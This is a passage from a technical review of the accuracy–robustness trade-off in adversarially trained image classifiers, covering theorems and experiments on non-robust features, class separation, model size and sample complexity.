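A second theorem shows that standard training doesn't find the robust classifier. It applies to a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and assumes the weak features are slightly stronger, with η at least 4/√d, or 0.133 in the example. Standard training then produces more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces 95% on both. Under standard training, using any feature that is right more often than wrong lowers the loss, so the classifier uses all of them. Under adversarial training, a weight w on a weak feature adds wη to the correct class's score on average, but the attacker can subtract wε, which is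 at least twice as much, so the best weight is zero.

### A check on handwritten digits

To see whether real data behave like this, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, treating each pixel as a feature. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, their reasoning predicts that a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds roughly 0.2. The adversarially trained classifier did ignore pixels below a threshold, while the standard one gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from about 14% to 76%. (The published test figures contain an error, since they put the defended model's robust accuracy above its clean accuracy.)

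The researchers ranked the pixels by correlation and trained a classifier on only the top-ranked ones, using standard training. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, as in the invented task. Some of the weakest correlations may be accidents of a finite training set, though, and those would shrink with more data.

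### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The pixels in a linear classifier are easy to inspect, but a deep network combines thousands of pixels into features of its own, which nobody can list. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found a way to test for non-robust features without listing them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the task above, the strong feature scores 0.9 before an attack of size 0.2 and 0.7 after it. The rescaled average of the weak features scores 0.95 before and −0.95 after.

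The main experiment on CIFAR-10 went like this:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Assign each training image a wrong class by a fixed rule, the next class on the list. Every dog, for example, becomes a frog.
3. Use PGD to alter the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network classifies it as a frog. To a person it still looks like a dog.
4. Label the altered image "frog".
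5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

A person looking at this training set would think every label was wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, while guessing gives 10%. If it had learned what dogs look like from the training set, it would have called real dogs frogs, and its accuracy would have been close to zero. Only the perturbations connected the images labeled as frogs with real frogs, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real frogs.

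Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. They also scored the new networks against the shifted labels, so classifying a dog as a frog counted as correct.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

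The control shows that not every small perturbation would have worked. The first row also shows how strongly standard training can favour non-robust features. The visible shapes predicted the training labels too, but the new network relied more on the faint patterns.

When the researchers instead chose the wrong class at random for each image, test accuracy was 63.3%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, the networks scored 44% with the fixed rule and 55% with random classes, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original test set. A version with nine groups of ImageNet classes gave 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random classes. Those figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes involved are dogs, so a program that always answered "dog" would be right more than half the time unless the researchers balanced the test set.

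### Filtering the non-robust features out

The relabelling experiment shows that standard networks use non-robust features, but not how much accuracy they would lose without them. Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to measuring that loss. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded its response to each training image in the layer just before the final decision. For each image, they then altered an unrelated training image in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same response. The resulting image has the patterns that the robust network uses, but its other patterns come from the unrelated image and so don't predict the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a standard network. They then trained networks on each dataset with standard training.

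| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Filtering the training data, with no other change, made a network with standard training moderately robust, so vulnerability to adversarial examples isn't purely a fault of the training method. The researchers checked this robustness with up to 2,500 PGD steps, and the network's accuracy under attack levelled off.

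Most of the drop from 95.25% to 85.40% probably comes from rebuilding the images rather than from removing the non-robust features. With the control dataset, whose rebuilt images kept the features of a standard network, clean accuracy still fell to 87.68%. Rebuilding therefore seems to account for about 7.6 of the 9.9 points, and the missing non-robust features for the other 2.3. This is a rough estimate, since the two sets of images may not be equally distorted. The adversarially trained network, which learned from the original images, lost 4.4 points.

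### Objections and later tests

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently replicated the relabelling experiment. Nobody reported a failed replication, but researchers disagreed about what the results meant.

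Goh suspected that robust features might leak into the perturbations. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If labels are assigned at random, the feature no longer predicts them. But an attack that pushes each image towards its new label might shift the feature by 0.1 in the right direction, and a network could learn from that small shift. Goh found that leakage explained a little of the result with random labels, and found no evidence of it with the fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, robust features are so strongly associated with the wrong class that a shift of 0.1 can't reverse them. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random labels.

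Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. He also produced adversarial examples for data that had no non-robust features. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors in a model, or "bugs". The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because models would still learn useful features that an attacker can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats adversarial examples that come from bugs separately from those that exploit useful features.

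Eric Wallace showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong label too. He trained a new network only on images that an earlier model had got wrong, using the earlier model's answers as labels, and it still did well on the real test set. The new network in the relabelling experiment may therefore have just been copying the old one. The original team accepted the comparison but replied that copying a feature improves accuracy on real images only if the feature is useful. For example, if a model calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, a new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

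In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how useful these features are to systems that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that worked well for classification, which they call shortcuts, were of little use there, while robust features remained useful. This matters for what a network learns about images, but it does little to weaken the argument about the accuracy cost, because clean accuracy measures classification, where the shortcuts work. Their other finding is stronger evidence against the 2019 account. Networks that learned without labels from data restricted to robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so filtering the data does not reliably produce a robust model.

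Non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical data, where a developer might have more reason to worry about discarding a faint but real sign of disease. Non-robust features can also mislead standard models without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images where this happens and adversarially trained models do better. The accuracy cost is therefore a net figure, because adversarial training corrects some errors but introduces more.

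*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds evidence that adversarial training removes these features. It studies small models that must reproduce their inputs while storing more features than they can keep apart, which is known as superposition. The adversarially trained models systematically dropped the non-robust features. The proposed explanation is that non-robust features add to the loss when an attacker reverses them, and also interfere more with other features.

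None of this proves that dropping non-robust features must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give an example with two features in which it doesn't. The first feature separates the classes perfectly, even under attack. The second is also predictive, so standard training uses it and produces an accurate classifier that an attacker can fool. Adversarial training ignores the second feature and produces a classifier that gets every case right, with or without an attack. Accuracy falls only if the robust features leave some cases undecided, and critics argue that this doesn't happen with real image classes because they do not overlap.

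### Later theorems and what they assume

The theorem from 2018 covers one invented distribution. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a limit that holds for any distribution. For classification, it is

clean error + robust error ≥ share of inputs whose predicted class a permitted perturbation can change,

where robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. The proof is short. If a perturbation changes the classifier's answer on an image, the two answers can't both be right, so the image counts towards at least one of the errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of ordinary images, and an attacker can change its answer on 30%. Its robust error is then at least 28%.

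For regression, where the model predicts a number, Bahmani measures the loss as half the squared error. The ordinary and adversarial risks then add up to at least one-sixth of the average squared change that an attacker can cause in the prediction. For example, suppose the true relationship adds up 100 inputs with a weight of 0.1 each, and the measured outcome also contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most accurate model uses the true weights and has an ordinary risk of 0.125. An attacker who may shift each input by 0.2 can move its prediction by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. The two risks must therefore total at least 4/6, or 0.67, so the adversarial risk is at least 0.54. Smaller weights would give the attacker less influence but make ordinary predictions worse.

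Bahmani's limit is very general because it doesn't settle whether its main condition holds. It implies that robustness reduces accuracy only if every nearly optimal model is sensitive to small changes on many inputs. The limit allows an accurate model to be robust as well if it is smooth, meaning that small changes to its inputs change its predictions little. Bahmani works out the condition for a family of polynomial models, where robustness becomes harder to achieve as the degree rises, but doesn't establish that it holds for photographs.

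Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved under narrower assumptions that defending a model does reduce its accuracy. His models are simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models. They learn a new classification task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. The inputs in each class follow a multidimensional normal distribution, and the two classes are mirror images of each other. Kumano assumes that the network has enough layers and that the attacker's ℓ2 budget is less than half the distance between the class centres.

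For independent features, the most accurate classifier gives feature i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is its mean in class +1 and λᵢ its variance. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's budget. Adding τ has the same effect on the weights as increasing every feature's variance. This barely changes the weight of a feature that is already noisy, but sharply reduces the weight of one with a small mean and low variance. Ilyas and colleagues had found a similar effect in their analysis of normal distributions.

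An example with two features shows how large the effect can be. The first feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker's budget is 0.5.

| Classifier | Weight of noisy feature | Weight of faint feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 | 20 | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Most robust | 0.54 | 0.23 | 86.1% | 70.6% |

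Accuracy falls by 12.6 points. Kumano proved that some accuracy is still lost even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples of each, if the informative features have at least two different variances. If their variances are all equal, adding τ scales every weight by the same factor, so the decisions don't change and no accuracy is lost.

Normal distributions always overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply if real image classes do not. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart, and averaged the results over five runs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%. That 3.4-point loss could be due to chance, because the standard deviation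 of clean accuracy between runs was nearly 4 points.

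## Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust

Tsipras and Kumano proved that making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on tasks whose classes overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found no such overlap in four common image datasets, where images of different classes lie much further apart than an attacker can move them. They also proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any data with this property. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

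### How far apart image classes are

Data are r-separated if any two inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart. If r is larger than the attacker's budget ε, a picture of a cat and a picture of a ship can each move towards the other by the full budget without meeting. For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues searched for the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm.

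| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 is 54 of the 255 brightness steps. Two attacks that each shift brightness by 8 steps can close only 16 of them. SVHN has the tightest margin, but its distance of 24 steps is still more than 16.

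These figures leave out a few bad examples. In SVHN, the researchers removed three of the 73,257 training images, including both copies of an image labeled once as a 1 and once as a 5. Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear twice, labeled once as a dog and once as a cat, and two very noisy images. No classifier can label both copies of an image correctly when their labels differ, with or without an attack.

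### A classifier that makes no mistakes

Suppose that r is 0.1 and that a classifier has every possible picture in each class. It could then assign an input to the class that contains the nearest picture. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the nearest cat and at least 0.2 from the nearest ship. If an attacker changes it by 0.03, it is still at most 0.03 from the nearest cat and at least 0.17 from the nearest ship, so the classifier still answers "cat".

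Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a short proof. Their classifier gives each class i the score

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

and picks the class with the lowest score. The proof has two steps:

1. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most the same amount (the triangle inequality). Each score therefore changes by at most 1/r times the size of the move.
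2. On an unaltered input, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2r / r = 2. A change smaller than r keeps the correct score below 1 and all the others above 1, so the label stays correct.

The property in step 1 is local Lipschitzness. A function f is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r if |f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ L × dist(x, x′) for every class i and every x′ within r of x. The constant L limits how fast the scores can change near x, and here L = 1/r.

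Nobody could build this classifier, because nobody has every possible picture of a cat. A version that used only the training images would lose the guarantee, since a new cat may lie closer to some training ship than to any training cat. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether ordinary networks can represent such a solution, by training some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. This shows that it has enough capacity to label those images robustly, but its training included their labels, so the result is not evidence about new pictures.

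### What a finite sample can establish

Yang and colleagues reply that Tsipras's invented task isn't r-separated. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its normally distributed noise is unbounded, so any input typical of one class can also occur in the other. They argue that the trade-off doesn't carry over to real images, because real image classes are separated and the usual perturbation budgets are too small for his bound to apply.

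The theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, which weakens this reply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but they expect nearly identical images from different classes to be too rare to matter on these test sets.

A sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap completely. In a sample of 50,000 examples from Tsipras's task with 900 weak features, any two examples will differ widely in at least one noisy feature. The closest pair with different labels will therefore typically be more than 3 apart, well above the perturbation budget of 0.2. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that task.

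A control experiment by Yang and colleagues also supports this. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was still 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both exceed the required 0.062, although nobody can predict random labels on new images. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the real labels. Much of the measured separation therefore reflects how far apart any two images are when they have 3,072 values each. The measurements rule out near-duplicates with conflicting labels as a widespread obstacle in the dataset, but they don't establish that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs in general.

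### Where trained networks fall short

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Yang and colleagues then trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked each trained version with ten steps of PGD. One method, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. Another, gradient regularisation, penalises large input gradients. The last column gives the estimated local Lipschitz constant on test images, where a lower number means a smoother network.

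| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strongest penalty | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

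The adversarially trained network resisted the attack on 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. This difference between training and test accuracy, called the generalisation gap, is about 50 percentage points. On clean images, the same network has a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for standard training. Adversarial training therefore made the network nearly robust on its training images, but that robustness generalised poorly.

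Smoothness alone doesn't explain the results. Gradient regularisation made the network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but gave half the robust accuracy. Smoothness protects a classifier's decision only if the correct class also scores well above the others, which is why the proof requires class scores at least 2 apart.

These measurements are from 2020, and a stronger attack lowered most of the robust accuracies by another 1 to 5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now has about 94% clean and 74% robust accuracy, so much of the shortfall was due to the methods and data of the time.

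Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to discourage memorising. It worked best on SVHN. With TRADES at a medium penalty, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, while the robust generalisation gap shrank from 33.3 points to 7.9. However, about 17 of the 25 points by which the gap shrank came from a fall in robust accuracy on the training images, from 87.7% to 70.3%, rather than from better performance on new images.

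On CIFAR-10, the same combination raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. Clean accuracy was still 7.4 points below that of an undefended network with dropout. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly reduced robust accuracy.

On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, the drop in clean accuracy depended on the size of the network. TRADES at its strongest penalty lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. A larger network reached 98.73% robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy, which was 99.59% with the defence and 99.51% without it. A robust solution may therefore exist but be too complicated for a small network.

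### Simple classifiers and complex ones

Preetum Nakkiran had already made a theoretical case for that argument in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). He constructed tasks on which every simple classifier is either inaccurate or easy to fool, but a more complex one is both accurate and robust.

In his first task, the label is +1 or −1, and each number in the input equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 such numbers, the total averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 200, so a linear classifier that adds them up is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the total by 20,000, far more than that average. But every original number was exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two undoes the attack and is right 99.997%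 of the time with or without an attacker.

Among linear classifiers, this task has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that uses one of the numbers is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds up three is right 51.5% of the time on ordinary inputs but only 13.3% under attack, because all three numbers must then be correct. Nakkiran proved a general limit of this kind for classifiers that add up a selection of the numbers. That limit comes from the family of classifiers, whereas the limit in Tsipras's task comes from the data.

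The rounding fix takes little computation, so Nakkiran built a second task in which robustness takes an enormous amount. The label is a function g of a string of random bits, and g is so complicated that no program can predict its output much better than chance without taking exponentially long. The input contains the bits and also the label, encoded as one very small number. An ordinary classifier reads the label from that number, but an attacker can erase it with a small change, and then the classifier has to compute g.

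*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) showed, in response to Yang, that separation between the classes doesn't remove this difficulty. For example, a grid might have one data point in each cell, placed slightly above or slightly below a flat surface. The label depends only on which side the point is on, so a linear classifier that uses the height is always right. But an attacker can change the height, so a robust classifier must know the label of every cell. A grid with ten axes and five positions along each has almost 10 million cells, and each further axis multiplies that number by five.

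Li and colleagues proved that, for some classification tasks, the network size needed for high robust accuracy grows exponentially with d, the number of values in each example, even though examples with different labels lie well apart. Fitting N training examples robustly takes only about N × d parameters. This would explain why a network can resist attacks on its training images but fail on new ones. But the exponential result applies to the worst possible arrangement of labels, and photographs with similar pixel values tend to show similar things. If images vary along only k directions, the network size needs to grow exponentially only with k.

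### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a more general relation between a model's size and its smoothness. They considered n training examples of d values each, with labels that are partly random, and a model with p parameters. Suppose the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. For a fixed noise level and quality of fit, its Lipschitz constant L must then be at least of the order of

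√(nd / p).

Here L limits how fast the output can change anywhere, with distance measured in ℓ2. Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but also keeping L around 1 takes about nd, which is d times as many. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd ≈ 154 million. With a hundredth as many parameters, L would have to be around 10. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the law leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

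For many kinds of high-dimensional data, including normally distributed data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call this condition isoperimetry, and their proof uses it. If the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1, a fixed function with a small L is therefore very unlikely to match all n of them. The probability is at most about exp(−nd / L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For any of them to match the labels, exp(p) must be about as large as exp(nd / L²), so p must be at least on the order of nd / L².

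A simple construction shows that the law can't be much stricter. The function has a smooth bump at each training example, as high as that example's label, and is zero everywhere else. Storing the positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers, and L stays around 1. This function fits the training data smoothly but returns zero for almost any new input, so a model can do well on training error and smoothness, which the law concerns, without having learned anything useful.

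Bubeck and Sellke gave what they called a highly speculative estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The estimate depends on how many dimensions photographs really vary in, which nobody knows precisely, and on treating the errors of good ordinary models as label noise. The noise matters because without it a small family of models might already contain a smooth and perfect classifier. Their law also does not apply when training stops before the model starts to memorise noise.

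Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker limit of √(n / p) for any bounded data. It also proves that L must be at least of the order of n^(1/d) however large the model is, although this matters only when n is exponentially large in d. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and dependent training examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to connect the law to performance on new data. It proves that if a model has fitted the noise and is smooth enough for the attacker's budget, its adversarial loss must be higher on new data than on the training set.

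For separated data without noise, the number of parameters a robust classifier needs depends on the ratio of the attacker's budget to half the distance between the classes. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) proves that a robust fit in ℓ2 needs essentially no more parameters than an ordinary one when this ratio is below 1 / (5N√d), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of values in each. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that threshold is about 0.00000007, so the guarantee covers only negligible attacks. The minimum network size grows with the ratio. When the ratio is one half, some datasets with 3,072 values per example require a first layer of at least 768 units.

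### When the classes overlap

Yang's theorem requires separated classes, but some possible photographs probably have no single clear label. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow two classes to overlap and let the classifier divide the inputs in any way. They study how far the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier can be from that of the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack.

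In any bounded part of the input space, the distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The √ε bound is weaker because it allows for corners, which adversarial training rounds off by, in effect, penalizing the length of the boundary. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of the order of ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, that is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for √ε, before multiplying by the constants.

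The theorem assumes that the two classes' densities are continuous and that one class becomes more common than the other at a steady rate or faster as you move away from the boundary. If the classes remained almost equally common over a wide region, the boundary could move far through it while adding almost no errors.

The earlier one-measurement example, with a tight class and a spread-out class, satisfies these conditions. A budget of 0.05 moves the best cut-off by 0.037, a budget of 0.1 by 0.076 and a budget of 0.5 by 0.44, so the shift is roughly proportional to the budget. Clean accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points at a budget of 0.1 and by 1.2 points at 0.5. A small shift barely lowers accuracy because the two classes are equally common at the Bayes boundary, so the extra errors in one class almost balance those avoided in the other.

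But Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the boundaries, not the test error. The number of errors a shift adds depends on how many inputs lie between the old boundary and the new one. In Kumano's setting with one noisy and one faint feature, the centre of each class is only 0.25 from the most accurate boundary. Many inputs therefore change sides when the boundary moves, and the defence reduced accuracy by 12.6 points.

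For a smooth boundary, the constant in the bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, multiplying 3,072 dimensions by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96, but no two images can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞. The bound is therefore uninformative for images of this size unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

A second version of the theorem covers classifiers trained on finite data. It requires about ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. Even with d = 10 dimensions, a budget of ε = 0.1 and C = 1.5, that is 10¹⁵ examples. The proof may require more examples than necessary, but Morris and colleagues expect that a tighter proof would still require about ε^(−d), because the sample must include points in every small region along the boundary.

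### From existing to being learnable

Even when a robust classifier exists and is easy to construct, standard training can fail to find it. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer networks. The training inputs in the proof have length √d and point in nearly perpendicular directions. A network that assigns one unit to each example can be robust, in that an attacker needs a change of about √d in ℓ2 to reverse a label. But with about d examples, gradient training that fits them all produces a network whose labels an attacker can reverse with a change of roughly constant size. The same change, added or subtracted, works on every training example. The proof covers only small datasets or those in which few examples lie closest to the boundary. It also applies only to standard training, so adversarial training might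 still find the robust network.

Restricting the learner to one family of classifiers can also make robust learning impossible. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a family that contains a perfectly robust classifier for each task considered. A learner restricted to this family can check which classifiers are robust around the training examples, but not which are robust elsewhere, so no amount of data guarantees that it will choose well. A learner allowed to return a classifier from outside the family can succeed, though it sometimes needs exponentially many examples.

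Finding a robust classifier may take too much computation even when there is enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, hid two well-separated classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional space and made the data look almost like random noise in every other respect. A simple linear classifier learns to tell the classes apart, but not robustly. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but any algorithm that works only with averages over the data, as gradient descent does, would need exponentially many examples to find it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

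Researchers designed these tasks to be hard, and no one has found anything similar in photographs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors, which is evidence that a robust classifier exists for pictures. But people don't learn from 50,000 labelled thumbnails, so their success doesn't show how much data and computing a network would need.

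## Whether more data, larger models and more computing remove the cost

More data, larger networks and more computing have all made image classifiers more robust, and more data has also reduced the accuracy lost by defending them. Whether enough data would eliminate that loss depends on which patterns the classifier has to give up. With enough examples, a robust classifier can use a pattern only if it is too strong for the attacker's allowed changes to cancel.

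### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a classifier can need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. In their task, every feature is a class mean plus normally distributed noise. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as weights. An attacker can shift every feature by 0.5.

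| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

A classifier that gave every feature a weight of 1 would be almost perfect with and without an attack, so the task has no lasting trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But a single noisy training example gives the right sign for only 58% of the 10,000 weights. The errors in the weights mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but they add up under attack because the attacker shifts each feature in whichever direction lowers the correct class's score. The attack lowers that score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one training example, the weights average about 4 in absolute value instead of 1, so the attack takes about 20,000 off a score that averages 10,000. With ten examples, it takes off about 7,500.

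In the general version, the noise grows with the number of features d, but one training example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy takes on the order of ε²√d examples, so for a fixed ε, 100 times as many features require about ten times as many examples.

No learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method has a robust accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing. In the proof, the attacker uses the training set to estimate the class means. With few examples and a lot of noise, the best estimate of every mean is close enough to zero to fit within the attacker's budget. The attacker subtracts these estimates from inputs of one class and adds them to inputs of the other. The training data then no longer helps to tell the two classes apart.

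The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of features. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's rounding example. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust, but one that rounds its inputs first needs no extra examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a layer that approximates rounding reduced the number of images a network needed to become robust on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of layer made no noticeable difference.

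### When no realistic dataset is large enough

The extra data can also grow exponentially with the number of features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved what they call the "No Free Robustness" theorem. For a dataset of any size, they construct a family of tasks with three properties:

- A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.
- A simple learner finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
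- Every learner has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family.

For 50,000 training examples, the construction needs 23 features. The first 22 are coin flips, each +1 or −1, and a fixed table gives the label for each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier gets the label from the sign of the last feature, but an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the table's entries, and because the table is random, those entries don't help predict the others. For almost all new inputs, the classifier can do no better than chance, which limits its robust accuracy to 50.6%.

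Each additional coin flip doubles the number of examples needed, so the obstacle in this task is the amount of data, and unlimited computing wouldn't help. In Nakkiran's second task, which also hides the label in a tiny number, the obstacle was computing the label from the other features.

Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on the data needed. If a robust classifier exists, a program that copies the label of the nearest training example will also be robust with enough training examples. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the number of images that guarantees this has about 3,700 digits. These theorems cover the worst case, such as a random table with no regularities to learn, whereas pictures of cats have a great deal in common.

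To see how far CIFAR-10 resembles the invented task, Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, about 2% of the variation remained, but a standard network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A standard network that used only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variation, classified about 43% correctly.

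They then discarded components 17 to 512 and kept the rest. A standard network reached 86% accuracy on these images, but a robust one had only 35% robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that generalise well and strong ones that generalise poorly, as in the invented task.

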